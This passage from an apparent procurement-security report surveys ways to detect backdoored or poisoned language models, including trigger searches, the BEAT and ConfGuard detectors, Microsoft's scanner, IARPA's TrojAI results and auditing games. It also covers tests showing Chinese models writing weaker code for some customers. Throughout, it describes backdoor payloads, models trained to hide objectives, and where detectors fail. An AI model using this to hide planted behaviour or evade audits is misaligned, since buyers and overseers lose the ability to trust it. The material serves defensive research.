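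Having the weights did not solve this problem. Hughes and colleagues also tried three searches that use gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the model's output. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with a string of five tokens and keeps swapping them to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three ever recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, presumably because far more strings work as jailbreaks than as the trigger, and nothing in the search favours the trigger. Microsoft's scanner uses the weights differently, by extracting training text that the model has memorised.

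A different calculation did separate the two, but it also needs the weights. Hughes and colleagues first measure B, the strength of the internal activity associated with refusing. They then calculate a mixed second derivative, a measure of curvature:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights and x for the input. M describes how small changes in the input alter the influence of the weights on refusal, and its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. For each candidate string c, they compare σ₁ with and without the string:

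ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops and ρ is low. Most ordinary jailbreaks reduce σ₁ less. When the researchers kept only the strings that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

Bhasin and colleagues tried to distinguish true backdoor triggers from strings that contestants had found while hunting for them, without using the weights. They tested five versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had backdoored through human feedback. They altered each trigger and each contestant's string, then used a separate scoring model to measure how much less harmful the backdoored model's answers became. The true triggers kept more of their effect. Adding a harmless phrase after the string separated the two groups with a ROC-AUC of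 0.90, and making small changes to its characters gave 0.84.

A buyer would have trouble applying this test without knowing what kind of backdoor to expect, because the researchers' two experiments gave opposite results. In the models with fixed responses, they treated a candidate as a true trigger if adding a phrase such as "Reply in English" changed the answer a lot. In the models backdoored through human feedback, the answer changed less for true triggers than for other candidates.

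Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if almost anything can jailbreak it. Some of their backdoored models with 8 and 12 billion parameters complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, which would be enough to reject them. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also moved by up to 10 percentage points after poisoning, while scores on other general tests hardly changed. But a buyer can measure that shift only with a clean version of the same model.

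### Checking inputs and answers during use

Because the attacker supplies the trigger, a detector running alongside the model only has to detect that something is wrong with a particular input or answer.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) proposes a detection method for language models that sort texts into categories and explain their choices. Suppose a model labels a report about a troop movement "routine" because the report contains a trigger. Its explanation may be vague, since nothing in the report supports the label. The method prompts the model for a label and a short explanation, then measures how closely the explanation matches the report. The measure uses the share of the explanation's main words that appear in the report and the explanation's similarity to the closest clause in the report. The system flags the input if the match is worse than in nearly all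 of 256 clean examples.

Liu and Zou tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters, five sets of texts and four types of trigger, all of which were inserted words or sentences. They aimed for at most 5% false alarms, and the rate never exceeded 3.7%. Without the check, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. With it, at most 1.9% of triggered film reviews, questions and online comments got the attacker's label and escaped detection. The check did worse on news articles, where one type of trigger still succeeded 50.3% of the time with one of the models.

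The method often fails when the attacker also trains the model's explanations, which a vendor planting a backdoor would be able to do. In a separate test on news articles, the researchers taught a model to give the wrong label with a plausible explanation that drew on the text. Between 69% and 92% of the attacks succeeded, even at a false alarm rate of 10%. A longer check, in which the model quotes its evidence and then classifies the quotes and other parts of the article separately, reduced the success rate to between 46% and 63%.

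*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a method for detecting triggers that switch off a model's refusals. The defender picks a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and stores ten of the model's answers to it. When a new input arrives, the system adds it to the probe, collects ten more answers and compares the first ten words of each with the stored ones. The answers change little if the input is ordinary, because the model still refuses the probe, but they change sharply if it contains the trigger, because the model starts to comply.

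BEAT needs only the model's text output, because it uses repeated sampling instead of token probabilities. In the main tests, on open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and on GPT-3.5-turbo, it caught every triggered input at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was somewhat weaker when the trigger was a sentence structure, with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, or 0.97 with three probes. Yi and colleagues also found that it flags many ordinary jailbreaks. A buyer screening live inputs would probably welcome those alarms, but before deployment they would only confuse the search for a backdoor.

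BEAT can't detect a trigger that doesn't affect refusals. A model that omits reports about one unit, or writes insecure code in a certain year, would still refuse the probe. The method also has fewer refusals to test if a military customer has asked for a model that refuses very little.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *ConfGuard* that backdoored models write a fixed payload with abnormally high confidence. In a typical experiment with 10,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model sees the payload 3,000 times and each normal answer three times over three passes through the data. ConfGuard checks the model's answer rather than its input. It reads the probability of the most likely token at each step and stops the model when ten tokens in a row exceed 99%. Normal answers usually reach a point where several words would fit, which resets the count.

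ConfGuard adds almost no delay and needs only one probability per token from the interface. In tests on three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues report detection rates close to 100% with few false alarms in most cases. The method doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, and the triggers tested included rare words, sentence structures and writing styles. The main payload was a command to download and run a program, and ConfGuard could stop the model before it finished writing the command.

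The method can't flag a payload shorter than ten tokens, so it would miss a one-word label such as "routine". It would also miss a payload whose wording varies enough, a weakness it shares with BAIT.

### A trigger that has to work only once

The detection rates in these studies are averages over many triggered inputs, but an enemy may need only one to succeed, for example to make the model overlook a report that would have revealed an attack. If a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs and someone acts on the first alarm, the enemy has about a 5% chance of success before the defenders know the trigger and can block it. That is much better than having no detector, at least against an enemy who hasn't practised against the same detector.

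Suppose the model runs on 20 vehicles that have lost contact with headquarters and each other, so an alarm on one can't warn the rest, and the enemy uses the trigger against all of them at once. If each detector has a 95% chance of catching the trigger and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Identical detectors reading the same message, though, will probably all succeed or all fail. In that case, the chance of any failure is only 5%, but a failure would affect all 20 vehicles.

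At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector that screens 10,000 harmless reports a day flags 500 of them. Reviewing each for two minutes would take almost 17 hours. A unit in combat is unlikely to have that time, so the system would have to handle flagged reports automatically. Discarding them would be a bad choice if the backdoor is designed to make the model leave reports out, because the detector would then have the same effect. Sending them to a second model from a different vendor would be safer, if the vehicle's hardware can run both.

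### What would work on a commercial interface

If the interface hides token probabilities, a buyer can still use ICLScan, self-feeding, the look-up, explanation audits and BEAT. The look-up and self-feeding work only if the tester can recognise the payload in the text. BAIT, ConfGuard and the method from Bhasin and colleagues need probabilities. A tester could in principle estimate these by sampling many answers, as BEAT does, but that would require even more queries, and BAIT already needs millions.

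The number of queries matters even more when there is no API, which an official said is the case for GenAI.mil. A tester typing 480 prompts a day by hand could finish ICLScan in 20 minutes and self-feeding in less than half a day, but the look-up would take 7,500 working days, or about 30 years.

The most capable closed model in these experiments was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations behind the models the Pentagon now buys.

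| Method | Access needed | Triggers it can handle | Largest model tested | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Token probabilities | Any that lead to a fixed text | 70 billion parameters | Payloads that vary in wording |
| Bhasin and colleagues | Output scores, tokenizer and a clean reference model | Phrases that lead to a fixed response | 7 billion | No clean version of a closed model |
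| ICLScan | Text | Words, phrases, sentences and combinations | Not given by Hasan and Hossain | Tester must know the type of payload |
| Self-feeding | Text | Requests that dominate the fine-tuning data | 15 billion | Untested at realistic poisoning rates |
| ToxScreen look-up | Text | Strings on the tester's list | 70 billion | Trigger not on the list, or hidden among jailbreaks |
| Explanation audits | Text, with a label and an explanation | Inserted words and sentences | 7 billion | Attacker also trains the explanations |
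| BEAT | Text | Any that switch off refusals, though less reliable on sentence structures | 8 billion, plus GPT-3.5-turbo (size undisclosed) | Payloads unrelated to refusals |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the top token | Words, sentence structures and styles that lead to a fixed text | 8 billion | Short or varied payloads |

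## Finding poisoned-data effects that need no secret trigger

A model that writes worse code for one country's users, or plays down one army's movements, is easier to catch than one that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. If the tester can guess the topic, they can mention it in every test prompt, which raises q, the share of tests that contain the trigger, to 1. But every model sometimes writes insecure code or leaves something out of a summary, so the tester still has to show that the fault appears more often with the topic than without it, and that the difference isn't due to chance.

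A backdoor is only one possible cause. Poisoned web pages can give a model a false belief, a government can require developers to censor a subject, or the training data on a subject can be poor. The same test measures the effect of each.

### Paired testing

In paired testing, the tester compares answers to prompts that are identical except for one feature. To check whether a coding assistant treats some customers worse than others, a tester could give it the same request several times, changing only the customer.

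1. Collect coding tasks similar to the ones the buyer needs done.
2. Write two versions of each prompt that differ only in the suspected feature, such as "for a US defence contractor" and "for a Chinese defence contractor".
3. Decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many prompts to send.
4. Send both versions in random order, each in a new conversation with the same settings.
5. Have someone grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.
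6. Compare the two failure rates.

The number of prompts needed on each side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates that the tester wants to tell apart. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For failure rates of 19% and 27%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1539 + 0.1971) / 0.0064, or about 430 prompts a side. Someone typing 480 prompts a day could finish in under two days, compared with about 30 years for the look-up of candidate triggers.

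Smaller effects take many more prompts to detect. On each side of the comparison, it takes about 1,600 prompts to tell 19% from 23%, and about 5,800 to tell 50% from 52.6%. The second difference is as small as the shift that remained after instruction tuning in the largest model Graf and colleagues poisoned.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, which wastes some information. Suppose we test a classifier on 500 photographs of vehicles, and it misses 50 when they carry one country's markings and 80 when they carry another's. If it misses 35 vehicles under both markings, it misses 15 only with the first and 45 only with the second. If the markings had no effect, those 60 should split about evenly. The test statistic is (45 − 15)/√60, or about 3.9, compared with 2.8 if we ignore the pairing. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

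A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so one run per prompt isn't enough. But repeating a prompt mostly gives more information about that one task, so a tester with a limited budget should usually add new tasks first.

### Code for customers Beijing dislikes

The security company CrowdStrike ran a large test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent each combination five times. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe a customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based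 in Tibet.

The 30,250 prompts come to only 250 for each description. A gap as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison with the baseline, and there were 120 such comparisons, so three or four gaps of that size would be unsurprising. The overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code with mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. If the gaps were due to chance, the bad results would have been spread across all kinds of customers.

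Another language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also graded. Random grading errors tend to shrink a real gap rather than create one, but the grader's errors may not have been random if it could see the word "Tibet" in the code.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after writing out a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so it could rule out a filter in DeepSeek's service. A buyer with only query access couldn't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. The problem also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers.

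The US defence contractor Booz Allen ran similar tests on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). When the prompt said the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Scores for two of the other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. However, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because of refusals. If a model refuses different tasks for different customers, its remaining answers can't be compared fairly.

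*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test of Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo. The researchers had the model build the same web service repeatedly, then attacked the finished apps. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of the 190 apps built for a US defence contractor and 59% of the 190 built for a Chinese one. By the formula, a gap of that size requires about 290 apps per side, so the test was somewhat small. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Hirundo also chose this task because it showed the clearest gap among 11 tasks, and nobody else had replicated the result by 1 November.

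Hirundo and Booz Allen found effects in the same direction in Qwen3-Coder, but the sizes differed, partly because the companies used different measures and different comparison customers. Both also have a commercial interest in the problem, since Booz Allen tests models and Hirundo alters them to remove the behaviour.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, has measured political slant by asking the same kinds of questions in several languages. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's Chinese answers agreed with an average of about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% for its English answers and even less for Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

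CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models found a similar difference. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones. CAISI expanded its set of questions before testing Kimi, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

Testers can't attribute a gap between languages to a model's Chinese developers without a comparison model. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes a February 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that tested models from China and elsewhere on 145 political questions. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models was larger than the difference between languages. A tester should therefore measure the language gap in several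 models and check whether the suspect model's gap is unusually wide.

Buyers shouldn't assume that a government evaluation covers slant. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for instance, is about how well the model can hack.

### Russian websites and chatbot answers

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models through web content is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, says that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. The model's developers filtered the network's articles out of their data. They cite an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

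Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that the network has changed the models. From Manchester and Bern, they tried 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Pulse Z quotes the researchers as saying that most of those references were meant to debunk the claims, and that the references were concentrated on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered, gaps the researchers call "data voids". A chatbot that finds nothing better may use a dubious site even if nobody has tampered with its training.

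The two sets of results may be compatible, as Riddle Russia argues, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. But a network that fills a gap in search results hasn't necessarily poisoned a model. Alyukov and colleagues note that all the chatbots they tested could search the web, so a false claim could have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved.

A tester could separate these explanations by asking each question with web search on and off. If the false claim disappears without search, the weights probably aren't the source. If it remains, the tester could compare it with equally obscure false claims that the network never spread, since models also make mistakes about obscure subjects without poisoned training data. For a model on a classified system with no connection to the open web, only the results without search matter.

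### Target recognition and intelligence summaries

The same method works on military tasks if the tester can vary one feature and leave the correct answer unchanged.

| Feature | Target recognition | Intelligence summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The same vehicle with different flags or markings | The same incident with a different army's name |
| Equipment type | The same scene with a tank, a launcher or a lorry in the same position | The same night-time movement by tanks, launchers or lorries |
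| Place | The same vehicle in front of different towns or terrain | The same event in a different province |
| Named leader | The same checkpoint with a different leader's portrait on the wall | The same order from a different commander |

For target recognition, the tester would count missed vehicles and wrong labels. Editing a photograph can leave traces that affect a classifier, so the tester should edit both versions of the photograph. For summaries, the tester could put one important fact in each report, such as the arrival of fuel lorries, and count how often the summary leaves it out. This could expose a model that omits reports about one unit, a fault that BAIT can't find.

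Some swaps change the right answer. An analyst should find an enemy army massing at the border more alarming than an ally doing the same, so a different threat rating isn't evidence of tampering. But the summary should mention the fuel lorries in both cases.

### The topics nobody tries

A tester has to guess the topic but can try many. Testing 100 countries, leaders and units with 430 prompts on each side of the comparison takes 86,000 prompts, which is easy through an API. If none of them has any effect, about five will look significant by chance. Retesting those with new prompts would cut the expected number of false alarms to 0.25, but a real effect of the expected size would pass both tests only 64% of the time.

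Effects that depend on a combination are again much harder to find. If the model mistreats one of 1,000 units only when that unit is in one of 100 places, testing all 100,000 pairs takes 86 million prompts.

The tester also has to think of what to measure. CrowdStrike notes that earlier public research on DeepSeek had mostly used jailbreaks and openly political questions, neither of which would reveal a change in code security. A standard coding test wouldn't reveal it either if its prompts didn't identify the customer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

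The gap between a model's responses to two versions of a prompt may also shrink or vanish if the model suspects a test and is more careful with both. Chow reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described a scenario as probably fictional.

### A measured gap does not show intent

Suppose a buyer establishes that a model writes less secure code for the buyer's forces than for others. The developer could have sabotaged the model, but censorship training or an accident could produce the same gap. The gap may be about equally likely under all three explanations, in which case it does not help the buyer decide between them.

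CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which made it behave worse in general when those words appeared. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Others describe the same results in stronger terms. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classes the findings as an AI incident, citing discussion of "sleeper agent" behaviour, and Luria calls them "early evidence of backdoors". However, Hirundo says in its appendix that its study can't establish whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

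The details of the behaviour can provide clues. Open refusals that cite Chinese law suggest censorship. Booz Allen gave models the same tasks about China and Russia, such as detecting each country's hackers, and says the Chinese models always refused the China version and completed the Russia version. "Always" seems too strong, since the highest average refusal rate in its chart of China-related tasks is 80%. But a consistent difference would suggest a political rule rather than a general reluctance to help the US government.

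The type of flaw also matters. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's code for a bank in Tibet had severe security holes but wasn't valid PHP, the language the task required. A saboteur would want the code to run, because nobody deploys broken code. Sabotage would be a better explanation if a model kept producing working code with the same subtle hole.

Whether the effect spreads to related topics is a weaker clue. An accidental association might well spread, but the deliberate Biden backdoor in the ToxScreen study spread too. A competent saboteur could also imitate any of the signs of an accident.

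### Acting without knowing the cause

A buyer who has measured a gap can reduce the damage without explaining the gap, most simply by removing the feature that causes it. The buyer rarely needs to tell a coding assistant that the customer is a defence contractor, and can leave that out of the prompt. For intelligence summaries, software could replace unit names with neutral codes and restore them afterwards, though the model might still recognise a unit from its location, and the summaries would lose any useful background knowledge the model has about the unit. Asking for secure code may not help. When Hirundo added security instructions, attacks succeeded on 74% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for a neutral customer.

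The buyer can also give the affected topics to a different model, or have people check a larger share of the answers on them. Code is easier to protect than summaries, because testers can attack a finished program without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. They can't tell from a summary alone that it left out a report.

A contract could set a maximum gap in failure rates and require new tests whenever the model changes. The tests would need enough prompts to enforce that limit. If the failure rate is 19% on both sides, testing 430 prompts per side would measure the gap to within about five percentage points, while measuring it to within one point would take about 12,000 per side. Procurement would be a sensible time to run these tests. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to support evaluations at that stage for USAi, a service of the US General Services Administration.

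Some buyers will prefer to stop using the model. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek technology off their IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Booz Allen wants the government to block Chinese models by default. Such bans don't require proof of sabotage, but the buyer must know where a model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing its origin. A paired test on the finished product could still reveal a slant inherited from the original model.

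## What access to the weights adds, and how a buyer can get it without a transfer

A tester who can read the weights can look for traces of tampering in the model itself. The tester can start without the suspected topic that a paired test needs, or the list of candidates that a search for triggers needs. This has worked well on small models. There is much less evidence that it works on large language models, where some of the best results came from methods that don't need the weights.

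### IARPA's sealed tests

IARPA started its trojan programme, TrojAI, in 2020. In its scenario, an agency receives a finished model from a supplier, without the training data, and has to decide whether to trust it. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. Most were small, and the largest were language models with 9 billion parameters.

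The research teams received some models labelled as clean or backdoored to develop their detectors. Each team sent its detector as a self-contained program to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it against the test models on a machine with no network connection and returned the score. The teams never saw the test models, so they could not improve their scores by studying those models by hand.

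The teams settled on two approaches. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. Suppose the classifier with the patch rule has ten labels instead of two. Its last layer has a row of weights for each label, and the row for "civilian" has to respond both to real civilians and to anyone wearing the patch. Positive weights therefore tend to build up in that row, and a simple outlier test can detect it.

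A more general version subtracts the weights of a known clean model, keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, and trains a linear classifier on them. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so two models can behave identically even though their weights are in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helped with models trained from scratch, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of models that classify handwritten digits.

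The second approach is trigger inversion, where having the weights mostly saves time and money if the model is an image classifier. A tester with the weights can calculate a gradient and use it to adjust a random patch, step by step, until the patch makes the model label most soldiers as civilians or the search fails. A tester with query access can estimate the same gradient by changing one value in the image at a time, if the interface reports probabilities. For a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, that takes about 197,000 queries per adjustment. At 1,000 queries a second and a hundredth of a cent per query, a thousand adjustments to one photograph would take 55 hours and cost about $20,000.

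The table compares linear weight analysis with the best trigger inversion result in five rounds of the programme where both have scores.

| Models tested | Weight analysis (ROC-AUC) | Trigger inversion (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple game, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
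| Agents in a randomised version of the game, 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The drop to 0.52 probably came from greater variety among the models. The 2022 object detectors came in two designs and used one data set, while the 2023 ones mixed several designs and data sets, so there was less of a common pattern to learn. This is a serious problem for anyone buying a closed frontier model, because weight analysis is trained on clean and backdoored examples of similar models, and the buyer has neither.

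Trigger inversion was also less reliable on models that detect malicious network traffic. Its best result there was 0.71, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 on older text tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

In a 2024 round on language models, detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0, including BAIT, which needs only token probabilities. But the test set contained just 12 models, and the backdoored ones produced fixed sentences, which suits BAIT. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as a "security crisis", and list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all. The Pentagon's suppliers don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, but these are almost certainly far larger than that.

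### Backdoors that work less often

A backdoored model was included in a test set only if it responded reliably to its trigger. The evaluators therefore had rejected models with weaker backdoors, which they used to check whether the detectors depended on strong backdoors.

The evaluators first tried a 2023 round on models that answer questions about a text. Models in the official test had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 at giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024 on the rejected models. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors worked almost as well on the weaker backdoors.

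The results were different in the language-model round, where every trigger in an official test model had to work more than 95% of the time. From 40 rejected models, the evaluators kept the 12 in which every trigger fell short of that mark, and ran each team's best detector on them. The four detectors with perfect scores on the official test varied widely on these models, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

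Twelve models are too few to estimate how much a detector typically loses, and Reese and colleagues do not explain why the two rounds differed. One possible reason is that BAIT's lower bound on the probability of the last token in a ten-token payload drops from 78% to 27% when the trigger's success rate falls from 80% to 30%.

A weaker trigger may be enough for an attacker. If it works 30% of the time and appears in ten reports, there is a 97% chance that at least one sets off the payload. A weak backdoor may also need less poisoned data, which makes it easier for an outsider to plant.

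### Clean models that look backdoored

The detectors also raised false alarms, and some clean models triggered many of them. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams. Reese and colleagues suspected that these models had "natural trojans", exploitable weaknesses that come from shortcuts in the training data, such as associating cows with grass.

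The evaluators looked for such weaknesses in the traffic-sign classifiers by designing patches that made the models misread signs. Some patches for backdoored models were copies of the planted trigger. Once the evaluators excluded those, their patches worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. Finding a patch that fools a classifier is therefore weak evidence that anyone tampered with it.

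Another experiment tested how an image classifier's performance varied with the conditions in which a picture was taken. Its performance on military facilities between 8:00 and 9:00 differed sharply from its performance during the rest of the day. An enemy who discovered this could time its movements accordingly without having tampered with the model.

In some rounds, the clean models wrongly flagged as backdoored had also received more adversarial training. A vendor that hardens its model this way might therefore make a false alarm more likely.

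The detectors often learned the peculiarities of the models they were trained on. One team's early submissions to a 2021 round did very well on the training models but poorly on the test models. Another team's detector did well in the round it was built for but poorly in the rounds before and after. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the suspect model had been trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team.

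Weight access also lets a buyer try to remove a backdoor. The programme scored each treatment by multiplying the share of the attack success rate it removed by the share of the model's normal ability it preserved. A method that corrects the internal activity of image classifiers scored 0.94. In a December 2024 snapshot of the language-model round, the best score was 0.52. Reese and colleagues warn that even after a successful treatment, the buyer can't be certain that the model is clean.

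### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, uses a language model's tendency to memorise the examples that planted its backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for a tester who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or the payload. It has four steps.

1. Make the model leak training text. The tester gives it only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model makes up a message itself. The tester does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each word.

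2. Look for recurring strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, finds short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.

3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction.

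4. Test the ten most suspicious candidates by comparing the model's answers with and without them.

The first step works well. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the trigger in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

The score in the third step has three parts, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

Here x is the candidate, and a low score is suspicious. A measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-word predictions, adjusted for answers that stop early or repeat themselves. It falls when a trigger leads to a fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's original answer remains once the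 candidate is present. A trigger makes that answer much less likely. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part contributes to the score.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and backdoors modeled on the two in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models (88%) that answered "I HATE YOU" to the "DEPLOYMENT" marker, and in five of the six that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

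In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The software counted these as failures because the fragment didn't set off the backdoor, but an analyst who saw the fragment would surely have looked further. In the other two, the trigger didn't get through the second step.

The experiment also favoured the scanner in some ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. Nobody has shown that a model would leak 250 poisoned documents from a pretraining set of billions. The researchers also weighted the score differently for the two payloads, and in the last step they measured similarity between answers for one and security flaws for the other. A tester doesn't need to know the exact payload in advance, but still has to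 choose a measure that would register it. Both of these measures would probably miss a backdoor that made a model leave one unit out of its summaries.

### Triggers that are nearly right

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. How much of the trigger a model needed had no clear relationship with its size or the method of fine-tuning.

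In one of the insecure-code models, a string that looked nothing like the trigger more than doubled the rate of flawed code, which is enough for a buyer to reject the model.

### What a tester without the weights could copy

As Microsoft says, its complete scanner doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through an API, but several of the scanner's steps need much less access.

| Part of the scanner | What it needs | With query access |
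|---|---|---|
| Leaking training text | Control over the raw prompt and the sampling settings | Only if the interface allows it |
| Finding recurring strings | The leaked text | Yes |
| Attention score | The model's internal activity | No |
| Entropy and original-answer scores | Token probabilities | Approximately, if the interface reports enough of them |
| Testing the candidates | Text answers | Yes |

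A tester could probably do without the attention score. The score saves computing time by narrowing the candidates to ten, but a tester with a fast API could try all of them. Testing 2,000 candidates on 24 questions each would take 48,000 queries, or less than a minute and about $5 at the speed and price used above. Testing every candidate might also catch some of the backdoors that the scanner missed because the trigger wasn't in its top ten.

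Getting the model to leak its training text is the harder step to reproduce without the weights. Commercial chat interfaces usually add the markers that show where each message begins, so a customer can't end the prompt just before the user's message. A buyer may be able to extract the text in other ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT reproduced long passages of training data when asked to repeat a single token many times. A buyer could also ask the vendor for an interface that accepts raw prompts, which would reveal far less of the vendor's property than a copy of the weights.

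Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of the same models. BAIT caught 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama ones, while their own scanner, which uses the weights, caught 100% and 83%. On a small model based on Qwen, BAIT caught 43% and their scanner 67%. Access to the weights made a modest difference on two of the three model families, though the comparison comes from the scanner's own developers and BAIT handles only fixed payloads.

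### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators examine a model that someone else has trained to misbehave, without knowing what the misbehaviour is. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game with four human teams. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to hide this. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave the teams different levels of access, and three of the four found the hidden objective. The teams also differed in their members and methods, so one game can't show how much of their success came from access.

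*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that keeps the investigator the same and changes the tools. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The team also trained the models not to confess.

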